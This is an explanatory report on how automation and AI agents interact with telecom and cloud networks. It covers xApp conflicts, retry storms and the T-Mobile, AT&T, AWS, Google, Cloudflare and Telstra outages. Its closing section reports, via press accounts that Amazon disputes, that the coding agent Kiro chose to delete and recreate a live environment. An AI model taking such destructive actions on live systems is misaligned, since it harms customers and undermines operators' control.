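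In 17 minutes and 276 control cycles, a detector that watched the programs' commands logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts. These counts are a poor guide to how often conflicts would occur elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately set up impossible demands. Each of the three slices was guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity but limited to 39%, and the guarantees added up to 120%. The detector also ignored repeats of the same conflict for 20 seconds, so the length of the run largely determined the count, which is why there are exactly three direct conflicts, one per slice, for every indirect one.

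The labels also differ from the O-RAN Alliance's. Sinha and colleagues count a direct conflict when a phone's guarantee exceeds its slice's limit, although those are two separate settings. They count an implicit conflict when a slice's share changed at least four times within a short period, and only one program was changing those shares. Counts from different studies can't be compared without checking such definitions.

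Conflicting commands also don't always cause harm. During two parts of the experiment, slices used more than their maximum in 13% and 39% of the measurements, because the base station's software treated the maximum as a rough share rather than a strict limit. The detector checked only the commands, so it could not detect whether a guarantee that looked impossible according to the commands had failed.

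Checking every combination takes more work when there are many programs, and Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to classify conflicts faster. In a simulation of 13 cells in central Dublin, the networks took about 0.12 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.41 milliseconds for a set of written rules. The fastest xApp cycle is 10 milliseconds, far longer than either, so the difference would matter only in a much larger system.

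The neural networks agreed with the rules almost perfectly, but those same rules had supplied the correct answers for training and testing. The accuracy figures show that the networks learned to imitate the rules, but don't show whether they can find conflicts the rules miss. Overall accuracy can also mislead when conflicts are rare. On one set of artificial data with ten programs, a standard network got 97% of cases right but scored only 67% on a measure that gives rare types of conflict the same weight as normal operation. Adding more examples of the rare types during training largely solved this.

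### Letting language models choose the programs

Li and colleagues gave the problem to language-model agents. When new intents arrive, one agent decides which to accept and which control programs should serve them. The system then runs the programs for two minutes and checks every KPI. If any KPI falls short of what was promised, a second agent looks for the cause and reports it to the first, which can revise its plan up to nine times.

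The test used a simulated network with 300 moving users, 17 control programs and 19 possible intents. Ten cases combined intents already in force with new ones. They included 29 new requests in total, six of which required performance that the network could not deliver under any plan.

For comparison, the researchers adapted several earlier methods, including *PACIFISTA* and the method from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), which uses network data to estimate how strongly each setting affects each KPI. The table shows in how many of the ten cases the network met every requirement it had accepted. The language-model results are averages over five runs.

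| Method | Cases with all promises kept | New intents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B with diagnosis | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B without diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 72B with diagnosis | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 72B without diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Estimated effects of settings | 7 | 0 |
| *PACIFISTA*, low tolerance for conflict | 6 | 0 |
| *PACIFISTA*, high tolerance for conflict | 1 | 1 |

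The older methods avoided breaking existing promises mainly by rejecting every new request. GPT-OSS 120B with diagnosis accepted about two thirds of the 23 requests that were feasible on their own, usually without breaking existing promises. Diagnosis helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one.

The language models had an advantage in the comparison because they could try again after a failure, while the older methods got only one attempt. The best version needed about two attempts per case on average. A failed attempt does no harm in a simulation, but on a real network it would mean at least two minutes of service below the level promised to customers. Newer models might need fewer attempts.

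Li and colleagues then ran a smaller version on a real radio cell in their lab, with two modems in place of phones, and it produced a hidden conflict. One program was already holding a modem to about 2 Mbps by adjusting the modem's share of the cell's capacity. A new intent specified a limit on how densely the cell packed data into that modem's signal. A different program controlled that setting, and the catalogue listed no setting or KPI that the two programs shared.

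The agent therefore approved the combination, but the density stayed at level 9, although the intent allowed no more than 4. The new program had brought the level down to 4 when it ran alone. But both programs sent their settings to the base station in the same control message, and each time the first program refreshed its own value, it erased the new program's. The agent tried another program for the same job, which failed in the same way, and then rejected the intent.

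This conflict came from a detail of the software that connected the two programs to the base station. Nobody could have found it by comparing the programs' goals, which were compatible, or by testing either program alone. The agents recognised the problem because they checked the result against the outcome specified in the intent. A system that checked only whether the base station had accepted the command could have missed it.

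### How much of the evidence comes from live networks?

None of these experiments used a commercial network. Li and colleagues describe their lab test as live because it used real radio equipment, but it involved one cell and two modems. Sinha and colleagues compared their work with six earlier studies of xApp conflicts. One used a worked example on paper, three used simulations, and two used lab equipment, with one and three phones. Their own test used real equipment with five phones, more than either of the earlier lab tests.

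Wadud and colleagues explain why better data is scarce. Most control programs are not open source, so researchers have to write their own. Installing several programs together doesn't always produce a conflict, and operators' safety and reliability rules limit experiments on live networks. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, which also relies on simulated data, describes research on managing these conflicts as still at an early stage.

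The lab results show that programs that work correctly alone can cancel each other's changes on real equipment. They can't show how often this happens in commercial networks or how many customers it affects. Researchers chose most of the program pairs because they expected conflicts, while an operator would try to avoid such pairs. But an operator may run far more programs across thousands of cells, where there are many more unmapped links.

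## How does a local fault become a nationwide outage?

Fibre links fail often, but customers rarely notice because the network moves their traffic to another route. A local fault becomes a national outage when the affected phones and servers react in ways that overload working equipment. These reactions can keep the network down long after the original fault is gone.

### A million phones trying to reconnect

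Take an invented core network whose registration system can register 1,000 phones a second and normally receives 100 requests a second. A fault then disconnects a million phones. Once the fault is over, each phone tries to register every 10 seconds until it succeeds:

1,000,000 / 10 = 100,000 requests a second

The repeated requests amount to 100 times what the system can handle. Engineers call such a surge a retry storm. How long it lasts depends on how much work the system does to refuse the excess requests.

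If refusing a request takes no work, the system keeps registering 1,000 phones a second. Normal traffic accounts for 100 of these, so the backlog of 1,000,000 phones shrinks by 900 a second and clears in 1,111 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

In practice, a system has to receive and read a request before it can refuse it. Let *c* be the work of refusing one request, as a share of the work of registering one phone. The backlog shrinks only if

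*c* × (phones waiting / 10) < 900

The left side is the capacity that refusals use up, and 900 is what remains after normal traffic.

| Phones waiting | Cost of a refusal (*c*) | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | About 19 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | About 27 minutes |
| 800,000 | 1% | About 36 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | Never |

If the fault disconnects a million phones and refusing a phone takes 1% as much capacity as registering it, refusals alone use all 1,000 units of capacity. The system can't register any phones, and the 100 that arrive every second in normal traffic join the backlog. The system recovers by itself if the fault disconnects only 800,000 phones.

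Several changes would get it out of this state. If the phones waited a minute between attempts, the backlog would clear in about 20 minutes. Doubling the capacity would clear it in about 12. The operator could also temporarily block 200,000 phones from trying so that the other 800,000 can register first, which engineers call load shedding.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of metastable failures, which continue after the event that triggered them has ended. It distinguishes stable systems, which recover from a temporary overload, from vulnerable ones. A vulnerable system can handle its normal load, but a large enough trigger can push it into an overload that sustains itself, for example through retries. The registration system with a refusal cost of 1% is vulnerable, although it normally uses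 only a tenth of its capacity.

Operators often accept this vulnerability to save money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the two can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

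Brooker (2021) welcomed the work by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how an ordinary design choice, the size of a server's queue, can keep the server from recovering after a temporary overload. The server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Its clients, the programs sending the requests, waited 5 seconds for an answer before trying again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue could hold 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still failing half an hour later.

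The longer queue did harm because requests waited in it too long. At 10 requests a second, the server clears a full queue of 35 in 3.5 seconds, which is within the clients' time limit. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so clients give up and send new requests before the server reaches the old ones, and the server spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. An engineer might well choose the longer queue so that the server refuses fewer requests.

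*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to components that destabilise one another as each tries to stabilise itself. The client retries to get its answer, while the server tries to clear its queue, which includes repeats of requests it has already answered. As with the conflicting controllers described earlier, neither component is faulty alone. In the paper's model, having clients wait longer after each failed attempt prevents the failure. Serving original requests before retries also prevents it, without the extra waiting.

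Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly cloud and internet companies, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they took from public reports. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs made up about 45% of the triggers, and engineers used load shedding in over 55% of the recoveries. The researchers looked for such failures in reports of serious incidents, so their collection shows how these failures unfold but not how common they are. It includes no mobile networks, but two American operators have had outages with much the same pattern.

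### T-Mobile, 15 June 2020

In June 2020 T-Mobile was adding routers in the southeastern United States. Its engineers assign a weight to each link between routers, and traffic takes the path with the lowest total weight. While preparing a new backup router, T-Mobile gave the wrong weights to the links of a different router, which could not carry call signalling (the messages that set up calls). The mistake had no effect while the normal route worked. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, reconstructed what followed in its *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020).

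At 12:33 pm Eastern time, a fibre link failed. The remaining routers followed the weights and sent the signalling to the router that couldn't pass it on, which cut off the Atlanta area. The fibre link recovered on its own 12 minutes later. T-Mobile's statement, quoted by Donelan (2020) in *FCC Seeks Comment on Effects of June 15 T-Mobile Outage*, said that circuit failures of this kind happen on every mobile network.

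By then a retry storm had begun. To make calls over 4G or Wi-Fi, a T-Mobile phone first had to register with the part of the core network that sets up calls. The registration system recorded the server each phone had last used and was supposed to try another if that one failed. Because of a software error, it kept sending phones back to the last server, which was now unreachable. The error had been in the network for months, probably unnoticed because no region had become isolated since T-Mobile installed the software. Phones kept trying over Wi-Fi, then over 4G once the link returned, and each failed attempt added to the congestion.

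T-Mobile's engineers thought the fibre link was still causing the trouble, so they shut it down to move traffic elsewhere. Because the weights were still wrong, the shutdown cut off Atlanta a second time. The engineers realised their mistake almost immediately but could not undo it remotely, because their management tools relied on the path they had just disabled. They needed an hour to reach the equipment and restore the link. The lack of a separate management connection had also contributed to an outage at CenturyLink in 2018.

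The network's design had kept the congestion within the Atlanta region until the link came back and a new wave of registration attempts spread it further. Traffic for Atlanta's registration system moved to other regions' systems, and overload controls meant to protect busy servers also sent excess requests there. Servers in those regions became congested too, and the software error kept sending phones back to them. At around 3 pm, registrations began to fail across the country.

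The failure also spread to T-Mobile's older networks. Phones that could not connect within 10 seconds fell back to 3G or 2G for calls while still trying to register on 4G, so they added load to both. As calls on the older networks failed, the nodes that route calls to those networks kept resources reserved for calls that had already ended, until they had too little computing capacity left. These nodes also route 911 calls, so emergency calls failed too, even though a phone can make one without registering.

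The FCC estimates that at least 41% of all calls on T-Mobile's network failed during the outage. Of the 134,874 emergency calls that reached the network, 23,621 (17.5%) failed. T-Mobile reported that completed calls fell 18% from the previous Monday. The 41% and 18% figures are compatible because people redialled. Someone who got through on the third attempt added two failed calls without reducing the number of completed calls.

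Any controller that uses completed calls as a KPI can miss much of a failure, because retries can hide it. T-Mobile's systems did not record attempts that failed at registration or in the earliest stages of a call, so better analysis of those records would not have revealed them. At 2:41 pm the company began telling emergency call centres that 911 calls were still getting through.

Service returned to normal at 12:46 am, more than 12 hours after the fibre failed. Engineers had reduced retries, added registration servers, asked another company to block incoming calls, and turned off the overload controls. T-Mobile later corrected the software error and permanently cut the retries its registration servers allowed from four to two.

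The congestion outlasted the fibre failure, as in a metastable failure. But the engineers cut the link again before anyone could learn whether the first storm would have subsided on its own.

### AT&T, 22 February 2024

At 2:42 am Central time, during routine night maintenance, an AT&T employee added equipment to expand the network. Another employee had configured it incorrectly, and nobody had done the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), downstream equipment lacked controls to contain the error and passed it further into the network.

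The network then entered "protect mode", an automatic response meant to stop a failure from spreading to other systems. This response cut the connection between the cell towers and the equipment that processes voice and 5G data. By 2:45 am, three minutes after the change, AT&T had lost voice and 5G data service nationwide, and every phone had to register again before it could use either service.

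The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to 911. A phone without normal service can usually still make emergency calls through any tower it can reach. In this outage, phones that attached to another operator's tower could make those calls, but phones that attached to an AT&T tower could not, because the voice system behind it was disconnected. If the AT&T towers had stopped working altogether, more emergency calls might have gone through, because phones would have looked for another network.

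AT&T took almost two hours to roll back the change. All the phones then tried to register at the same time, and there were far more of them than the registration systems could handle. To register 125 million devices in one hour, a network would have to accept nearly 35,000 a second. Most customers had service again by early morning, but engineers had to block access to congested systems and reboot equipment. Registrations didn't return to normal until 12:30 pm. Some calls kept failing after that, and full recovery took at least 12 hours.

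AT&T's backlog shrank after the rollback, so the outage resembles the slower recoveries in the first table more than the one that never ends. The FCC's account doesn't show how much the engineers' intervention contributed to the reduction.

Protect mode turned a configuration error into a complete loss of voice service. It may also have prevented something worse, but the FCC does not estimate what the error would have done if it had spread. The FCC finds that proper controls on the next piece of equipment would have prevented the outage, so a much narrower response would have been enough. It also criticises AT&T for failing to prepare for large numbers of phones reconnecting at once, which is inevitable after protect mode.

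The earlier energy-saving controller that switched off a valley's only cell had the same kind of omission in its target. A target that only requires stopping an error from spreading can be met by disconnecting every customer. T-Mobile's overload controls had a similar gap, because they relieved one region's servers but ignored the load they added to the others.

### Which steps were automatic?

The automation in both outages was of the ordinary kind, with no AI agents in the FCC's accounts.

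| Outage | Step | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Setting the wrong link weights | People |
| T-Mobile | Sending signalling to a router that couldn't carry it | Automation |
| T-Mobile | Retrying, and directing phones back to an unreachable server | Automation |
| T-Mobile | Shutting down the repaired link | People |
| T-Mobile | Moving the excess load to other regions and older networks | Automation |
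| T-Mobile | Cutting retries and adding servers | People |
| AT&T | Configuring the equipment wrongly and installing it without review | People |
| AT&T | Passing the error on and entering protect mode | Automation |
| AT&T | Rolling back the change | People |
| AT&T | Registering all the phones again at once | Automation |
| AT&T | Blocking access to congested systems and rebooting equipment | People |

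People made the original mistake in each case, and automatic responses spread its effects. Apart from T-Mobile's software error, those responses largely worked as designed. People also did most of the recovery, which took far longer than the spread. If an agent replaced the people who made the original mistake, all the automatic responses would still be in place, so a wrong setting from the agent could have the same consequences.

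### What would a faster controller have changed?

At AT&T, a controller would have had three minutes to detect and remove the faulty equipment. People can rarely diagnose a fault that quickly, so automatic checking could have made a large difference. After 2:45 am, a faster response would have helped much less. An instant rollback would have saved about two hours, but the phones would still have had to register again, which took most of the 12 hours.

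At T-Mobile, almost two and a half hours passed between the fibre failure and the nationwide collapse, long enough for a person to limit the retries. The engineers were slow mainly because they suspected the wrong cause. An agent with the correct diagnosis could have acted much sooner, but one with the engineers' wrong diagnosis could have shut down the link within seconds and cut off Atlanta again even earlier than they did. If it managed many regions, it might also have repeated the mistake elsewhere before anyone noticed the effect of the first. Like the engineers, it would have needed a separate connection to reverse its action.

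The 5G standards already include some of the necessary monitoring. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) describes a network function that detects and predicts surges in signalling and identifies the devices or systems causing them. The standards leave the response to the operator's policy.

Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience*, simulated several kinds of response at a single site with up to 16 servers for connecting phones. Phones that got no answer within one second tried again, up to five attempts in total. Extra servers came online one at a time.

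When each extra server took 2 seconds or more to start, a controller that reacted to a sudden surge connected only about 15% of legitimate phones, however aggressively the researchers tuned it. Deciding faster didn't help because the servers still needed time to start. Tuning mattered much more when the surge built up over 30 seconds. With servers that each took 5 seconds to start, a more aggressive setting raised the share of phones connected from 19% to 88%.

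To avoid a backlog in a sudden surge, the controller has to begin early enough:

lead time = (servers needed − servers running) × start-up time per server

Going from one server to 13 takes a minute, at 5 seconds per server. The researchers let two language-model agents read a calendar of events so that they could start servers in advance. The agents used an entry about a football match at Wembley to estimate the crowd, and had servers ready when it arrived. They connected 99.7% of legitimate phones during the event while using about a quarter of the servers on average. Keeping all 16 servers on gave a higher overall resilience score than either agent, but cost much more.

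The simulation also included an attack by hijacked devices. A controller with fixed rules blocked 94% of the malicious attempts, but it also treated the football crowd as an attack and refused 14% of legitimate phones. Such a controller could make the same mistake when millions of phones reconnect after a rollback. The agents avoided this error because they used the calendar to anticipate the crowd. However, one agent took 8 seconds to recognise the attack and the other took 29, so the design leaves the immediate control of servers to a conventional program.

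T-Mobile's fibre failure and AT&T's configuration error were unscheduled, but AT&T's surge of registrations was predictable because it was bound to follow the company's own rollback. A controller with advance notice of the rollback could have prepared extra capacity or let phones reconnect in groups. That preparation would probably have saved AT&T more time than a faster rollback.

Extra capacity can still fall short if the servers share computers with other work. When Chatzimiltis and colleagues added this sharing, heavily used servers slowed down, but the agent had no measurement of the slowdown. It prepared the same 13 servers as before, and its resilience score for the event fell from 98% to 76%. Keeping all 16 servers on didn't solve the problem either, because each server ran more slowly as the shared computers filled up.

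## What happens when the automation itself causes the outage?

At T-Mobile and AT&T, people made the first mistake and automation spread it. Sometimes the automation itself makes the first mistake. In the clearest example, software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, deleted a working set of network addresses in October 2025.

### How AWS deleted its own addresses

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia took down or badly slowed many websites and apps (Constellation Research, *AWS delivers outage post mortem*, 2025). It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DNS returns the address of a load balancer, a machine that shares requests among many servers. Without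 that address, the program can't connect, even if the database is working.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the closed loop that keeps these addresses up to date. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, applies the plan to the DNS. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so updates continue if one fails.

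Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, gave more detail in a conference talk that December, which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published as a machine transcript. Because the Enactors all do the same work, they take turns using a lock, a DNS record that names the one allowed to make changes. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Normally all three lose out about equally often, but that night one of them lost several times in a row and fell far behind. (The plan numbers below are only for illustration.)

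| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use, then waits for the lock | Idle | 109 |
| 2 | Still waiting | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting old plans | 110 |
| 4 | Finished | Deletes plan 110, because it is much older than 145 | None |

The slow Enactor's check of the plan's age was correct when it ran, but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. AWS already had a way to avoid this. Each update began by confirming that the Enactor still held the lock, and DNS rejected the whole update if it didn't. The Enactors did not confirm the plan's age in the same way.

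The designers had considered that an old plan might briefly replace a newer one, and accepted the risk because the next update would correct it. They hadn't expected a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. Suppose the Planner writes a plan every *t* minutes and the clean-up keeps the latest *k* plans. A late Enactor then becomes dangerous when

delay > *k* × *t*

If the system produces a new plan every minute and keeps 20, a 20-minute delay is enough to trigger the fault. With a new plan every 10 minutes, the delay would have to last more than three hours. Howard said that most of the new plans came from routine changes that could have waited, and that the fault would never have appeared if the system had produced fewer plans.

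The next update should have filled the empty record. But each update also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that engineers could roll back, and the system had to make both changes or neither. The previous plan no longer existed, so the software could not save the pointer and the whole update failed. All three Enactors had the same weakness, so having three of them didn't help.

Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer were all there to improve reliability. Testing would probably have missed the way they combined to cause the outage, because it depended on rare timing. After the outage, AWS built a formal model to check every state the system could reach, and found that the original design was correct. Later code changes had introduced the fault,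 so a formal check of the original design would not have found it.

### How three hours became fourteen

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms, and its engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools also relied on the Enactors. The engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40.

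The first fault lasted just under three hours, but the disruption continued until 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began. Other automatic systems started to fail in the meantime.

One AWS system manages the physical computers that run customers' virtual servers. It checks each computer every few minutes and holds a lease on it, a record that expires unless the system renews it. AWS doesn't start new virtual servers on a computer without a lease. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to set up again that its attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

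AWS calls this congestive collapse. It resembles the long queue in the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, where the server spent its time on requests that had already expired. The engineers had no established recovery procedure, so they tried several other measures before limiting incoming work at 4:14 am and restarting some of the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout because they didn't need a new lease to keep working.

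New virtual servers could now start, but a backlog delayed the settings that connected them to the network. The health-check system for AWS's network load balancers brought these servers into service before their settings had arrived, so a check could fail on healthy equipment and then pass the next time. As a result, the system kept removing equipment and putting it back, an oscillation caused by late information, like those described earlier.

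The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to a group of data centres that appears to have failed. This took working capacity out of service. Suppose an application runs in three such groups, each able to carry half its traffic. Removing one leaves just enough capacity, but removing two leaves only half of what it needs. At 9:36 am engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back into service and stopped the connection errors.

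Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, waited much longer. After login credentials expired, automation tried to replace the computers in their clusters, but the replacements couldn't start. The unfinished repairs stopped the clusters from answering queries. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October.

### What AWS changed

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region on the morning of the outage. According to Kazuya's transcript, engineers had a tested fix for the timing fault by 22 October, and the automation was running everywhere again by 28 October. The company also announced changes to the systems that failed later:

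- **Failover:** a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.
- **Lease manager:** regular large-scale tests of its recovery process.
- **Network settings:** a control that accepts less new work as the queue gets longer.

The failover limit will probably help in more situations than the fix for the timing fault, because it works no matter why the health checks are wrong. But when a lot of equipment really has failed, the limit will keep some of it in service longer.

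AWS could leave the address automation off for days because it plans capacity weeks or months ahead. Howard recommends designing systems so that engineers can freeze them in their current state, and then working out how long the systems can run while frozen.

### Google's maintenance software stops its network control

Google's network could also run in a frozen state, but not for long enough. Google Cloud (2019) reported that on 2 June 2019 its maintenance software stopped its network control programs in several places at once.

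Google runs many copies of these programs, so the failure of one has no effect on capacity. Before work on a data centre, the maintenance software moves programs to other computers or stops them until the work is over. That day, two wrong settings and a bug combined:

- Google had configured the network control programs to stop during maintenance instead of moving.
- It had marked the groups of computers that ran them as eligible for a rare type of maintenance.
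- The bug allowed maintenance in one place to stop groups of computers in other places as well.

The maintenance began at 11:45 am Pacific time. The network kept forwarding traffic for several minutes without its control programs, as Google had designed it to, but then lost the routes between the affected locations. Traffic crowded onto the remaining links, and customers couldn't reach some Google Cloud regions.

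Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their tools had to compete for bandwidth on the same congested network. They took until 1:01 pm to find the cause and stop the maintenance software. By then the stopped programs had lost their configuration data, which engineers had to rebuild and distribute. Full service returned at 4:10 pm, almost four and a half hours after the maintenance began.

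Google ran copies of its network control programs in several locations to protect against separate failures, but a single program had the authority to stop them all. Google therefore planned to make its computer management software reject any request to stop programs in several locations at once. This would protect the network even if the program sending the request had an undiscovered bug. Google also planned to save the configuration data at each location and let the network run longer without its control programs.

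### Cloudflare's clean-up task

Automation meant to improve safety caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic for other businesses. Some of its customers use their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks where to send traffic for those addresses. Staff used to remove addresses by hand when a customer asked. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the company automated this task as part of a programme to replace risky manual changes.

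The new task was supposed to request a list of the address ranges awaiting deletion. Its request included a filter for those ranges but left the value blank, so the server ignored the filter and returned every customer's ranges. The task then started deleting them all. Within 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges before an engineer stopped it.

Customers or staff could restore about 800 of the ranges by announcing them again. The task had also deleted the service settings for the other 300 or so, and repairing those took until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the deletions began. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the task running by itself. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) classifies the incident as a clean-up of something still in use, which also describes the deletion at AWS.

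Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much of the network. The task withdrew about 22 ranges a minute on average, so a breaker set to trip after 100 withdrawals would have stopped it in less than five minutes. Like AWS's failover limit, the breaker would not need to detect what had gone wrong. But it would also interrupt a large deletion that Cloudflare intended, and someone would then have to approve the rest.

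### Telstra's clocks agree on the wrong year

In July 2026, an outage at the Australian operator Telstra showed how redundant equipment can converge on the same wrong result. People triggered the outage during maintenance, and automatic systems then spread the error. No AI agent appears in the investigators' account. Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage* (2026) reports that the outage affected 8.8 million people.

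A mobile network needs the right date partly because its equipment uses security certificates that are valid only for a set period. The equipment gets the date from time servers, which are arranged in levels by how many steps they are from a reference clock, such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, traces the failure to 2020, when Telstra allowed servers to take the time from any source they could find, including servers that were getting the time from them. Before that, a server could take the time only from the level above or from others at its own level.

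In October 2025 the Melbourne server kept losing its usual source, so staff connected it to a GPS card inside the same unit. This put the server one step from a reference clock, and other servers began to follow it. The card, however, had a known flaw. GPS satellites broadcast the week as a number from 0 to 1,023 and then start again from 0, so a receiver has to know which cycle it is in. In the week of the outage, the number was 378:

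April 2019 + 378 weeks = July 2026

August 1999 + 378 weeks = November 2006

A software update would have made the card choose the right cycle. Telstra had decided it didn't need the update because the card was not the server's main source of time, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). The card became the main source in October 2025, but staff did not properly document the change and nobody reviewed the decision, even after a supplier sent a reminder in January 2026. Like the slow Enactor at AWS, Telstra was relying on a check that was no longer valid.

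On 8 July technicians replaced the Melbourne server's chassis to fix a power fault. When they switched it back on at 2:50 am, the card restarted and the server began sending out a date in 2006. Network equipment guards against a bad clock by comparing several sources and accepting the date that most of them give. But Telstra's time servers were copying one another, so the wrong date spread until most of the sources were giving it.

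Majority voting works well only when the sources make their mistakes independently. If each of three independent clocks has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 1%, this is about 0.03%. If two of the clocks copy the third, the chance returns to 1%, although an engineer would still see three clocks in agreement.

At about 4 am, systems that register phones began to reset, and those still running couldn't cope with the phones trying to reconnect. Another system wrote the wrong date into the records for about 30,000 blocks of addresses, which prevented phones using those addresses from connecting even when there was enough capacity. TelSoc reports that the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions at its peak.

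Telstra isolated the Melbourne server at 7:11 am, more than four hours after the error began. The technicians had not checked the server's time after the work, and its alarms did not appear in the standard monitoring tools. Most customers on monthly contracts had service again by 12:12 pm, but the last problems continued until 11 July. Telstra made welfare checks after 604 failed emergency calls, and the investigation later found eight more failed calls, according to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026). The company reported no harm to the callers.

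An incorrect response can be harder for automation to handle than no response. AWS's customer support site had this problem in October 2025. The site could bypass an account system if it failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

In *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*, Telstra accepts the findings and says it has moved its services to newer time servers at all three sites.

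### How far do these outages apply to AI agents?

After the AWS outage, Constellation Research asked what would happen if AI agents amplified problems in the same way. No agent made the harmful change in any of these four outages, unlike in a smaller AWS incident in December 2025 that involved the company's coding agent, Kiro. The programs followed fixed rules and did not choose their own goals. Even AWS's Planner only calculated which load balancers to use, for a purpose its engineers had set. The outages therefore provide no evidence of how often an agent would choose a bad plan.

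Some of the rules were misspecified because they relied on measures that only usually matched what the engineers wanted. AWS's clean-up used a plan's age to decide whether it was still needed, AWS's health checks treated a failed test as proof of broken equipment, and Telstra's equipment treated agreement between clocks as proof of the right date. The programs applied these rules without searching for ways to score better, so this wasn't reward hacking.

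An agent might have done better than the clean-up programs. If told to remove plans that nobody needed, it could look up which plan was in use. It might also question a request to delete every customer's addresses. But if an agent spends several minutes planning, the network has more time to change before it acts than it would with a program that acts at once. Checking again just before acting would help, though another agent could still change the network between the check and the action. A safer method is to have the network reject a change if the conditions the agent checked no longer hold, as AWS's DNS did for the lock.

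Running several agents and taking a vote may not add much protection either. Copies of the same language model have the same training, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes, much as Telstra's clocks did.

AWS could build a formal model of its Enactors because they followed written rules. With a language-model agent, engineers could formally model only the software around it, such as the code that limits its actions.

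According to Kazuya's transcript, Amazon's AI assistant Q helped engineers investigating the AWS outage build the formal model and compare it with the code that had been running. When they gave it the logs, it pointed to a failure at 6:49:33 UTC, although the outage had started at 6:48. It had found an effect of the fault instead of the cause. This still helped the engineers narrow their search, but an agent with permission to make repairs might have started fixing the wrong thing.

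Parts of the network outside the core are also risky to hand to an agent. Technology Audit Partners lists DNS, routing and time among the functions that a whole network relies on, and warns that neither spare equipment nor geographic separation is enough to protect them. The failures at AWS, Google and Telstra each involved one of these functions.

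## Have AI agents caused outages, and do they prevent more than they cause?

AI agents have caused outages, but the two best-documented cases each affected one service or one small company, and neither was in a telecom network. One involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses, and the other involved PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Several operators credit automation with large reductions in network faults. Most of that automation is not built on language models, however, and the operators' figures provide little evidence about rare, nationwide failures.

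### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro change a live system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran, and customers then lost access to the system for 13 hours.

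Amazon accepts that an interruption occurred but disputes the cause. In its public reply, it blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China and that the event was brief. Neither statement gives a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

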